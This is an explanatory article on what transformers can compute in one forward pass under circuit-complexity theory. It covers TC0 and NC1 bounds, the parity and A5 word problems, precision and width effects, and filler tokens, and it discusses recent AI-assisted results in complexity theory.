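# How chain of thought and context length change what transformers can compute

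## Transformers, circuits and complexity classes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind essentially all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and produces one more token. The number of layers is the same for a ten-word question and a hundred-page document. Theorists use circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the networks of logic gates that can solve them, to study how this restriction limits what transformers can compute. They also study how those limits change when a model writes out intermediate reasoning or works with a longer text.

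### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the usual formal version, which omits some engineering detail but keeps the parts that matter here.

The pass starts with embedding, which replaces each of the $n$ input tokens with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position in the sequence.

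Each layer then has two steps. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the model computes three others, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the product $q_i \cdot k_j$, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted sum

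$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Models run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. In models that generate text, position $i$ uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The feedforward step then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies by another matrix. The layer adds the result of each step to the existing vector.

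After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token. To generate longer text, it appends that token to the input and runs another forward pass. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens that the model generates this way before its answer.

The theory concerns which of these steps can run in parallel and which must run in sequence. Within a layer, the model can process all $n$ positions at once, because each one needs only the vectors from the layer below. The layers must run one after another. A model with 60 layers therefore performs 60 rounds of attention and feedforward computation before it outputs a token, whether $n$ is 10 or 100,000.

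### What "size" can refer to

People use "bigger" for at least five different quantities.

Parameters are the learned numbers in the matrices, and the model size quoted in headlines is usually the parameter count. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of values the model stores for each token at each layer, the $d$ above. (Kolaitis and Sengupta instead use "width" for the product of $d$, the number of heads and the number of bits.) Precision is the number of bits in each of those values. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and generated, that the model can read at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as a typical figure.

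A transformer's parameter count can grow much faster than its depth. In a common design, each layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the width, so doubling the width quadruples the parameter count without adding layers. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family of 2020, the smallest model had 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and the largest had 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, or 1,400 times the parameters for 8 times the depth.

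The theorems depend on the model's numerical precision. If the number of bits stays fixed while $n$ grows, a model cannot spread its attention evenly over the whole input, because each weight would be $1/n$ and would eventually round to zero. Theorists therefore often let precision grow as $\log n$ ("log precision"), which is about the number of bits needed to write down a position in the sequence. For a million tokens, this is 20 bits.

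### Languages, and why the inputs have to grow

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions. A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. A model recognises the language if it answers yes on every string in the set and no on every other string. A transformer becomes a recogniser if it outputs a probability instead of a next token, with one half or more counting as yes. Considering only yes-or-no questions loses little generality, because a question with a long answer can be split into yes-or-no questions about each bit of the answer.

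The definition has to cover strings of every length, because a lookup table can solve any problem whose inputs have bounded length. For inputs of at most 300 bits, the table would need around $2^{300}$ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it would still be finite, so every such problem would count as solvable. It is more informative to ask how fast the resources needed to solve a problem must grow as the input grows. A complexity class is a set of problems that share an answer to this question.

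A result about complexity classes does not on its own give the input length at which a particular model starts to fail. Even if no constant number of layers is enough for all $n$, 100 layers could be enough for every input anyone will ever type.

The abstract transformer fits the definition by design. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that the input length $n$ is not one of its parameters, so the same transformer takes inputs of any length, as a simple automaton does. A real model takes only inputs that fit in its context window.

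### Circuits and the classes built from them

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, gates combine them, and one output gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from an input to the answer. Depth is therefore the time the circuit takes if all gates that are ready work at once. Circuits resemble a transformer's stack of layers, which is why they have turned out to be better for measuring what transformers can compute than the older classifications of grammars and automata.

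A single circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. "Polynomial size" means the number of gates stays below some fixed power of $n$.

| Class | Limit on resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
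| TC0 | As AC0, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two binary numbers |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to $\log n$, polynomial size; gates with at most two inputs | Evaluating a formula such as (x AND y) OR (NOT z) |
| L | Working memory proportional to $\log n$, enough for a few pointers into the input | Finding whether a path joins two points of a graph |
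| NL | As L, but the machine may guess, and the answer is yes if some run of guesses succeeds | The same question when the edges are one-way |
| NC | Depth at most a power of $\log n$, polynomial size | Computing the determinant of a matrix of integers |
| P | Time at most a power of $n$ | Evaluating an arbitrary circuit on a given input |

The classes are nested:

$$\mathsf{AC^0} \subsetneq \mathsf{TC^0} \subseteq \mathsf{NC^1} \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{NC} \subseteq \mathsf{P}$$

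Only the leftmost inclusion is known to be strict. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so TC0 is larger than AC0. Nearly all complexity theorists think that the classes from TC0 rightward also differ, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has ruled out even that TC0 equals P. So a claim that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one forward pass because the problem lies outside TC0 usually depends on an unproved conjecture, stated or not.

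A further condition is uniformity, which *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) defines as the requirement that a single algorithm, given any input length $n$, can produce the matching circuit $C_n$. Theorists normally also require this algorithm to be very simple. Without uniformity, circuit families can solve problems that no algorithm can. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the task is to accept a string if its length is the number of a program that eventually halts. All strings of a given length have the same answer, so the circuit for that length only has to output always yes or always no. A family of these tiny circuits exists, but no algorithm can generate it, because no algorithm can decide which programs halt.

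The chain above is for uniform classes. Some papers drop uniformity and work with P/poly, the version of P that allows an unrelated circuit for each input length $n$. For transformers, the equivalent question is whether one set of weights must work for every $n$, as in a trained model, or whether the weights or the model's width may change with $n$.

### Three test problems

Most of the theory, and many of the experiments, come back to a few problems. Each stands for a different place in the chain.

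Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For 10110 the answer is yes. The natural method is to read the string in order and flip a bit at every 1, which takes $n$ sequential steps. A circuit with majority gates can instead compute parity in constant depth. For every odd $k$, it checks in parallel whether the string has at least $k$ ones and fewer than $k+1$, then takes the OR of the results. Parity is therefore in TC0, but it is provably not in AC0. The TC0 construction shows that a task can look sequential even when it can be done in parallel.

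The A5 word problem is the one that nobody knows how to solve without intermediate steps. A word problem is the task of finding the combined product of a sequence of elements. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives the simplest example, the integers under addition, where the word problem is finding a sum. In A5, the elements are the 60 even permutations of five objects, meaning the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.

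One way to picture it comes from the line-tracing task in *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026). Five lines start in rows 1 to 5, and each permutation reroutes them. Take three permutations:

- $a$ sends row 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1
- $b$ sends row 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3
- $c$ swaps rows 1 and 2, and swaps rows 3 and 4

The sequence $a, b, a, c$ then works out as follows.

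| After | Line 1 is in row | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | Line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $a$ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| $b$ | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| $a$ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| $c$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In the yes-or-no version, the question is whether every line is back where it started, and in this example the answer is no. Counting helped with parity but does not help with this problem, because order matters. Applying $a$ then $b$ puts line 2 in row 4, while $b$ then $a$ puts it in row 3.

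Grouping the permutations reduces the number of rounds. Multiplying the first pair and the last pair at the same time, then combining the two results, takes two rounds where the table took four. With 1,000 permutations, repeatedly pairing up neighbours takes 10 rounds. Each round is a small lookup, so the whole problem fits in depth proportional to $\log n$, which puts it in NC1. The A5 word problem is therefore "serial" in this literature only in the sense that, as far as anyone knows, the number of sequential steps must keep growing with $n$, even though it can be much smaller than $n$.

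This belief rests on David Barrington's 1986 proof that the A5 word problem is complete for NC1. Complete means that the problem is in NC1 and a very weak (AC0) computation can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

The main step of the proof makes an AND gate out of multiplication. Suppose one stretch of the sequence multiplies out to a permutation $\alpha$ if condition A holds, and to the identity (the permutation that moves nothing) if it fails. Suppose another stretch does the same with $\beta$ and condition B. The proof joins the first stretch, the second, the inverse of the first and the inverse of the second, in that order. If either condition fails, the factors cancel to the identity. If both hold, the product is $\alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1}$, which is not the identity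 for well-chosen $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in A5. Each AND makes the sequence about four times as long, so a formula of depth proportional to $\log n$ becomes a sequence of polynomial length. The construction fails when the order of multiplication does not matter, because $\alpha\beta\alpha^{-1}\beta^{-1}$ is then always the identity.

Barrington's theorem covers every finite non-solvable group, which roughly means every finite group that can't be built from a series of commutative pieces. A5 is the smallest such group. Many papers instead use S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, and the theorem applies to it too. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups. The smallest case is parity, which is the word problem of the group with two elements, "flip" and "leave alone".

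Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, explain that this puzzle became the standard test because it is a bare version of state tracking, the task of finding the final state from a starting state and a list of changes. Following the characters in a story, the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a running program all have this form. Such tasks need not all be as hard as A5. A story in which people only walk from room to room could be much easier, because each person's location depends only on their latest move.

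The third problem is graph connectivity. The input is a list of edges and two points, and the question is whether a path joins the points. The problem is complete for L if edges run both ways and for NL if they are one-way. It is at least as hard as the A5 word problem, because the picture of the five lines can be treated as a graph, and whether line 2 ends in row 3 is then a question about whether two points are connected. Connectivity also parallelises in a similar way. The first round finds all pairs of points joined by one edge, and later rounds find all pairs within two edges of each other, then four, then eight. The reach doubles each round, so about $\log n$ rounds cover a graph of $n$ points.

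### Whether TC0 and NC1 have been separated

As of early December 2026, no one had proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. This needs checking more often than it used to, because AI systems have settled many open problems in complexity theory within a few months. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (November 2026) still calls TC0 ≠ NC1 a "standard conjecture".

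A direct proof would need an explicit problem in NC1 that no TC0 circuit family of polynomial size can solve, and known lower bounds are far from that. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that there are no explicit bounds strong enough to matter against TC0 circuits beyond a small constant depth. There is a weak bound on the number of wires, the connections between gates. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists the best known result, which is that computing parity with threshold gates (a generalisation of majority gates) at depth $d$ takes at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, with $c$ about 2.41. The exponent is about 1.07 at depth 3 and about 1.00015 at depth 10.

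A surprisingly modest improvement might be enough. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form, for an NC1-complete problem and for every $c$ above 1, would imply TC0 ≠ NC1. As of August 10, 2026, the catalogue entry listed no improvement on 2.41 since 1997. There is also a known obstacle. Razborov and Rudich showed that "natural proofs", a broad family of proof methods, cannot work against circuits that can compute functions indistinguishable from random ones, and TC0 circuits can compute functions that appear to be of this kind.

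None of the recent breakthroughs gets around this. In October, OpenAI released a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, as reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The proof concerns a class next to L and doesn't separate any of the classes in the chain. A proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply, followed in November. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but finds in it no technique for separating the traditional classes. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, describes the first lower bound on Boolean circuits that grows faster than $n$, for the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. This bound can't separate TC0 from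 NC1 either, because the problem is already in AC0, since comparing every pair of items takes constant depth.

Experts disagree about whether a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), now expects one before long. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), does not expect to live to see one "by man or machine". A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself imply TC0 ≠ NC1.

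The conjecture could also be false, in which case the A5 word problem would have a constant-depth solution. Few theorists expect this. But Aaronson also recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which governs how fast computers can multiply large matrices, was 2. OpenAI's model proved in November that it is 9/4. It seems right to rely on TC0 ≠ NC1 while remembering that it is an assumption.

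### "Size doesn't change the computational class"

This slogan summarizes the limits on transformers, but it is too vague to be true or false. It has at least four readings, because "size" could mean any of the quantities above, and each could be held constant or allowed to grow with $n$.

1. More parameters at fixed depth. A developer widens the layers or adds attention heads, and keeps the number of layers. The slogan then means that no amount of widening brings in problems from a higher class. The width might be a constant, however large, or it might grow with the input, say in proportion to $n$.
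2. More layers. One version compares two constants, such as 60 layers and 120. Another lets the number of layers grow with $n$, for instance as $\log n$, so that longer inputs get more rounds of processing. Running the same layers repeatedly is a cheap way to do that.
3. More generated tokens. The weights stay the same and the model writes a longer chain of thought before it answers. What matters here is how the number of tokens grows with the problem: as $\log n$, as $n$, or as some higher power.
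4. Longer context. The window goes from 256,000 tokens to a million, say. The abstract transformer has no window, so this reading needs a different formal model, one with an explicit limit on what the transformer can read at once and a rule for text that no longer fits.

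## Circuit simulations that bound a single forward pass

Widening a transformer without adding layers does not let it compute anything outside TC0 in one forward pass, as long as the width grows at most polynomially with the input length. To prove this, one builds a circuit for each input length $n$ that gives the same answers as the transformer and whose depth does not depend on $n$.

### Replacing each step with gates

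Kolaitis and Sengupta credit the basic argument to Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), who built a small circuit for each part of a layer and then connected them. The argument is easiest to follow with constant width and log precision, so that each vector takes a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits.

Most of the steps can be done by storing a function as a table. One AND gate per row detects whether the input matches that row, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the rows in which that bit is 1. A function of $k$ bits needs $2^k$ rows, which is too many when $k = n$ but only $n^c$ when $k = c \log n$. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a function of two 10-bit numbers needs about a million rows, or about $n^2$.

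The circuit then follows the transformer through a layer:

1. The embedding at position $i$ depends only on the token there, because the circuit for length $n$ can have the position's own vector built in. A small table computes it.
2. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on two vectors, which together have on the order of $\log n$ bits. A table computes this too, and the circuit holds $n^2$ copies of the table side by side, one for each pair of positions.
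3. Attention combines values from different positions. In the simplest version, hard attention, position $i$ copies the value from the one position with the highest score, or the leftmost if several tie. The circuit compares all pairs of scores at once, and an AND gate checks whether position $j$ wins all its comparisons. Each bit of the result is then an OR, over all $j$, of "$j$ won and this bit of $v_j$ is 1".
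4. The feedforward step handles each position separately, so a table is enough. The same goes for adding the result to the existing vector.

Suppose the circuit for one layer has depth 10. Sixty layers then give a circuit of depth 600, whether the input length $n$ is 10 or 100,000, because a longer input adds gates in parallel without adding depth.

The argument fails if the number of layers grows with $n$. It also does not cover chain of thought because, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, a model that conditions on its own earlier output no longer fits the formal setup.

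### Why averaging needs majority gates

Hard attention simplifies real models, which use softmax and so give every position some weight. Theorists often study an intermediate version, called average-hard or saturated attention, which splits the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. Both softmax and average-hard attention must add as many as $n$ numbers, which AC0 circuits can't do.

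If the value at each position is its input bit and all positions have equal weight, the average is above one half exactly when most of the bits are 1. A circuit that computes averages can therefore compute majority, which is provably outside AC0.

Majority gates are also enough to add numbers. With some constant 0s and 1s added to its inputs, a majority gate can check for at least $k$ ones, for any $k$. To add 5, 3 and 6, which are 101, 011 and 110 in binary, the circuit feeds each bit into the gates as many times as its place value, so four times for the leading bits, twice for the middle ones and once for the last. Of the resulting 21 wires, 14 carry a 1, and this count is the sum. A row of gates checks in parallel for at least 1, 2, and so on up to 21 ones. The sum is the largest $k$ whose check passes.

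This works for $n$ numbers because each bit in a number of $c \log n$ bits is worth at most $n^c$, so the number of wires stays polynomial. For softmax, a lookup table computes the exponential of each score, majority gates add up the exponentials and the weighted values, and another table divides the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials. At constant width and log precision, the sum over positions is the only step that needs majority gates.

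### From hard attention to softmax

The first results concerned hard attention. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that no hard-attention transformer can recognise parity, or correctly nested brackets of two kinds, at every input length. Hao and colleagues then showed that everything such transformers recognise is in AC0, even with unlimited precision. The extra precision doesn't help because hard attention only copies vectors. For an input of length $n$, the initial vectors take at most one value for each combination of token and position, so the number of possible values is at most a constant times $n$. With one attention head, each new vector depends on the old vector and one copied vector, so each layer at most squares the number of possible values. After a constant number of layers, this number is still polynomial in $n$, so a label of order $\log n$ bits can replace each vector, however many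 digits the vector has.

In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2022), Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith argued that hard attention is too weak a model, because real attention heads can count. They proved that saturated transformers can recognise majority, and they trained transformers that learned to do so. They also proved that saturated transformers that store their values as floating-point numbers can recognise only languages in TC0.

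That paper also shows how much depends on the definitions. If the values can be arbitrary fractions, and the embedding and feedforward steps can be any functions whose output is not much longer than their input, a saturated transformer can recognise every language. It packs the whole input into one vector, and a single feedforward step then solves the problem. Claims that transformers are universal in one pass tend to use a loophole of this kind.

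These early bounds were non-uniform, which makes them hard to compare with classes such as L or P. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal fixed this by showing that a machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for a log-precision softmax transformer. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they tightened the condition to DLOGTIME uniformity, which means that an algorithm can answer any question about a particular gate in time proportional to $\log n$. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), the proof supplies subroutines that determine the type of any node in the transformer's computation and whether two nodes connect. This is plausible because the same few blocks recur at every position. Strobl, in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023), obtained a log-space-uniform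 bound for average-hard attention by replacing the attention part of Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit.

All of these TC0 bounds assumed about $\log n$ bits per number. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, showed that the bound still holds with more bits. For average-hard attention without layer normalisation (a rescaling step in real models), he needed no rounding. He stored each fraction as a pair of whole numbers and showed that each layer multiplies the number of bits by at most about $n$. With $L$ layers and $p$-bit position vectors, this gives on the order of $pn^L$ bits, which is polynomial. This does not contradict the result about arbitrary fractions, because Chiang used ordinary feedforward steps instead of arbitrary functions.

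For softmax, Chiang allowed any polynomial number of bits. At that precision, the exponential function no longer fits in a lookup table, but TC0 circuits can add up enough terms of its Taylor series because they can multiply or add $n$ numbers in constant depth. Floating-point numbers this long can differ so much in scale that writing their exact sum would take exponentially many bits. Chiang therefore grouped numbers of similar scale into blocks and added up each block exactly. Only the largest block total affects the rounded answer, except in a near tie, where the sign of the second largest determines which way to round.

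| Result | Attention | Precision | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn; Hao and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Non-uniform AC0 |
| Merrill and colleagues | Average-hard | $\log n$ | Non-uniform TC0 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Softmax | $\log n$ | Log-space-uniform TC0 |
| *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* | Softmax | $\log n$ | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
| Chiang | Average-hard | Unlimited | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
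| Chiang | Softmax | Polynomial in $n$ | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |

### What the bound excludes

Chiang gives the example of formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match. But deciding whether such a formula is true is NC1-complete, so no transformer covered by the bound can do this for formulas of every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

Every regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton can recognise, is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, a class between AC0 and TC0. Chiang notes that average-hard transformers with suitable position encodings can recognise all the regular languages in ACC0, including parity. If TC0 ≠ NC1, they cannot recognise the NC1-complete ones, such as the A5 word problem.

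Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems that a forward pass cannot solve exactly, and most of these results need weaker assumptions. For example, if TC0 ≠ P, a forward pass cannot exactly solve systems of linear equations or decide whether a given grammar generates a given string.

Uniformity gives a few limits that don't depend on any conjecture. General planning, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal, is complete for polynomial memory. Uniform TC0 fits within logarithmic memory, which is provably weaker, so it can't solve general planning. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 also can't compute the permanent, which is defined like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. But these problems are so hard that nobody expected a single forward pass to solve them. Proving unconditional limits for much simpler tasks requires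 a different method, which tracks how much information can move between positions.

### Constant precision

Real models do not use more bits for longer inputs, so on long enough inputs log precision assumes more bits than they have. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a constant number of bits the upper bound falls to AC0, for both softmax and average-hard attention. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that the AC0 bound holds even if the width grows polynomially with $n$.

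The limit again comes from summation. Suppose the hardware keeps three significant binary digits and rounds after every addition. It can store every whole number up to 8, but above that only 10, 12, 14, 16 and so on. A running total that increases by one at a time stops at 8, because 9 rounds back to 8. The total shows whether the input contains at least eight 1s, which an AC0 circuit can also determine by checking every set of eight positions. But the total is the same for 1,000 ones as for 2,000. Such a model therefore cannot compute parity or majority correctly for inputs of every length, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

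The result depends on the rounding rule, though. Suppose the model computes the average exactly and rounds only at the end. Let each 1 in the input contribute ½ and each 0 contribute 0, and suppose the hardware can store 0 and ½ but nothing in between. The average rounds up to ½ if it is above ¼, which happens exactly when most of the bits are 1, so a single rounding computes majority with very little precision. This is consistent with a result that *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* attributes to Chiang, Cholak and Pillay. Their upper bound for one fixed-precision model is a logic that can count, which is strictly weaker than uniform TC0 but not contained in AC0.

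TC0 is probably the more realistic of the two bounds for real models at current context lengths, even though their precision is constant. Graphics processors commonly keep running totals in 32-bit floating point, which has 24 significant bits and can count to about 16.8 million, well beyond a window of 256,000 tokens.

### Making the model wider

The proof so far assumes a constant width, which keeps the tables polynomial in size. The number of rows is $n$ raised to a power proportional to the width, which was 12,288 in the largest GPT-3 model. A table with $n^{12{,}288}$ rows still counts as polynomial, though it would be far too large to build. But if the width is $n$, a vector has more than $n$ bits, so the table has more than $2^n$ rows and the proof fails.

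The remedy is to do the arithmetic with gates instead of looking up the answers. TC0 circuits can multiply two numbers, or add polynomially many numbers, in constant depth. If the vectors have $n^3$ entries, the circuit for a score performs $n^3$ multiplications in parallel and then adds the results. This takes more gates than before, but the total is still polynomial because composing polynomials gives a polynomial, and the depth does not change. More attention heads only add more parallel copies of the circuit.

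Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) state the resulting theorem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. Log-space-uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose width grows polynomially in $n$, provided that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute the transformer's weights for each $n$. "Width" here covers both the length of the vectors and the number of filler tokens. Without the condition on the weights, one can still wire arbitrary weights into the circuits, but the bound becomes non-uniform TC0.

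The theorem covers any width that is polynomial in the input length $n$. With a width of $n$ and an input of 256,000 tokens, each layer would have about 790 billion parameters, and the theorem would still apply. It would also apply with a width of $n^{10}$. To solve a problem outside TC0 at fixed depth, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial. Exponential width would be enough, because the model could then store the answer for every input.

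But TC0 is only an upper bound, and a wider transformer may solve problems that a narrower one can't, even if the same bound applies to both. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Li and colleagues also showed that transformers with log precision and polynomial width can recognise everything in TC0. (Filler tokens give a similar match.) Theorists conjecture that transformers with constant width can't recognise some TC0 languages. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* says the formal version of this conjecture depends on a further assumption, that larger uniform TC0 circuits can solve more problems than smaller ones. The intuition is that a layer of constant width does about $n^2$ operations, which seems too few to simulate a circuit with $n^{10}$ gates.

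In *Circuit Complexity From Physical Constraints*, Prada and Mali (2025) argue that the standard classes are now too coarse to reveal much about practice, because they ignore the degree of the polynomial bounding circuit size. They propose classes that limit how fast a circuit can grow with input length, based on how many components fit into a region of space that expands at the speed of light. The complaint is fair whether or not those are the right classes, because TC0 allows both circuits with $n$ gates and circuits with $n^{100}$ gates, and only the first could exist for long inputs.

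### Bounded inputs and imperfect answers

Merrill and Sabharwal state that their negative results are asymptotic, so a transformer could still solve any of the excluded problems on short inputs.

A transformer of fixed depth can solve the A5 word problem on quite long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that recognise any regular language on inputs up to length $n$ with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 permutations and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding up.) The typical context window is 256,000 tokens, so the TC0 bound is compatible with an 80-layer model solving every A5 problem that fits in it. The result does not establish whether training finds these constructions or how much width helps in practice.

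The negative results also concern exact answers on every input, whereas for many tasks a model that is right 99% of the time may be enough. This difference matters much less for A5, because if A5 is hard for TC0 circuits in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Inserting a random permutation followed by its inverse between each pair of neighbours in a sequence, then merging each inserted permutation with the neighbour next to it, leaves the product unchanged. Adding one more random permutation at the end makes the sequence completely random, and undoing that last permutation recovers the original answer. A circuit that is right on most random sequences can therefore be used to solve any particular sequence by randomizing it several times in this way and taking a majority vote.

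### How far to trust the conjectures

The simulation theorems themselves would survive a proof that TC0 equals NC1, but they would no longer exclude the A5 word problem.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two conjectures of this general kind. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points in a network. The textbook algorithms take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and the working assumption in the field of fine-grained complexity was that neither exponent could be lowered. The paper lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

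Theorists had shown that both problems reduce to computing scattered entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, and took this as evidence that the matrix problem was hard. Claude's algorithm uses these reductions, then starts from a 1982 method for computing the whole product and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different route to a faster 3SUM algorithm and extended it to the version with $k$ numbers for every odd $k$.

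None of this is direct evidence about whether TC0 equals NC1. The refuted hypotheses were about the total number of steps, while TC0 ≠ NC1 is about how many steps must happen in sequence. 3SUM, for example, was already in AC0, because a circuit can test all the triples at the same time.

Part of the case for any such conjecture is that many capable people have failed to refute it, but recent results suggest that this is weaker evidence than it seemed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many researchers had come to see the central problem in their proof as one of the most reliably hard in the field, and that they had themselves tried similar approaches without success. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, has also been refuted. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports lowering his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI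 and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, then raising it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. TC0 ≠ NC1 could be overturned by a similar surprise, since a single constant-depth circuit family for the A5 word problem would refute it.

### Training as advice

Uniform bounds assume that one simple procedure produces the model for every input length. In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow argues that this poorly describes how people build neural networks. Developers use enormous resources to find the weights, then keep them fixed while the model runs. When technology improves, they train a larger model with entirely new weights. Fortnow thinks this resembles a non-uniform circuit family, in which each size has its own design that took great effort to find. Complexity theorists call such length-specific information advice. Fortnow had long seen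 advice as a technicality that rarely gave circuits much extra power, but he says AI changed his mind.

If he is right, mathematicians can prove far less about what lies beyond a forward pass. Uniform TC0 provably excludes planning. For non-uniform TC0, Fortnow wrote in October 2025 that nobody could rule out that it contains even NEXP, the class of problems that a machine with lucky guesses can solve in exponential time. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) proves a stronger lower bound, for a class inside NEXP, but assumes that a certain family of functions has small algebraic circuits and that there is a fast way to certify that circuits are unsatisfiable. Fortnow says it would be incredibly surprising if TC0 circuits could compute even P, and his point is how little anyone understands these circuits. In December 2026 he repeated on Computational Complexity that we have no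 real idea why neural nets are as powerful as they are.

The prompt can also supply advice. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that reads a description of a threshold circuit, followed by an input, and computes the circuit's output. Such transformers can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0 with fixed weights, provided the prompt includes a suitable circuit description of polynomial length for each input length $n$.

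One commenter on Fortnow's 2025 post objected to the model's other assumption, constant depth, because each new frontier model seems to have more layers than the last. Someone conceded in reply that asymptotics are hard to match to real systems, but suggested that networks have recently been getting wider and shallower, which makes parallel training more efficient, though "shallow" still means hundreds of layers.

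A more serious difficulty is that training is itself an algorithm. If developers could train the model for length $n$ in time polynomial in $n$, from data that a program could also generate in polynomial time, then everything the family recognised would be in P, and the undecidable problems in non-uniform TC0 would be irrelevant. But real training data includes the results of centuries of human work rather than the output of a short program, and a model can store some of those results in its weights instead of recomputing them. These stored results are close to what complexity theorists call advice, but their amount is finite, and nothing guarantees that it keeps growing with $n$.

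## Exact results for filler tokens and repeated layers

A transformer of constant width probably can't solve every problem in TC0, because each layer does only about $n^2$ operations, while TC0 circuits can have any polynomial number of gates. Filler tokens, which are blank tokens appended to the input, allow more computation. They carry no information, but the model computes a vector for each of them at each layer, and these vectors can hold intermediate results. With $n^2$ filler tokens, each layer makes about $n^4$ comparisons. The model processes all the filler in parallel in a single forward pass, whereas it has to generate a chain of thought one token at a time.

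Filler also helps models that generate text, in which no position can attend to later ones. Without filler, only the last input token can attend to the whole input, and each filler token placed after it adds another position that can.

### One filler token for each assignment of variables

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens recognise exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. Pfau and colleagues had left this question open in 2024, when nobody knew whether filler tokens let transformers recognise even all the languages in AC0.

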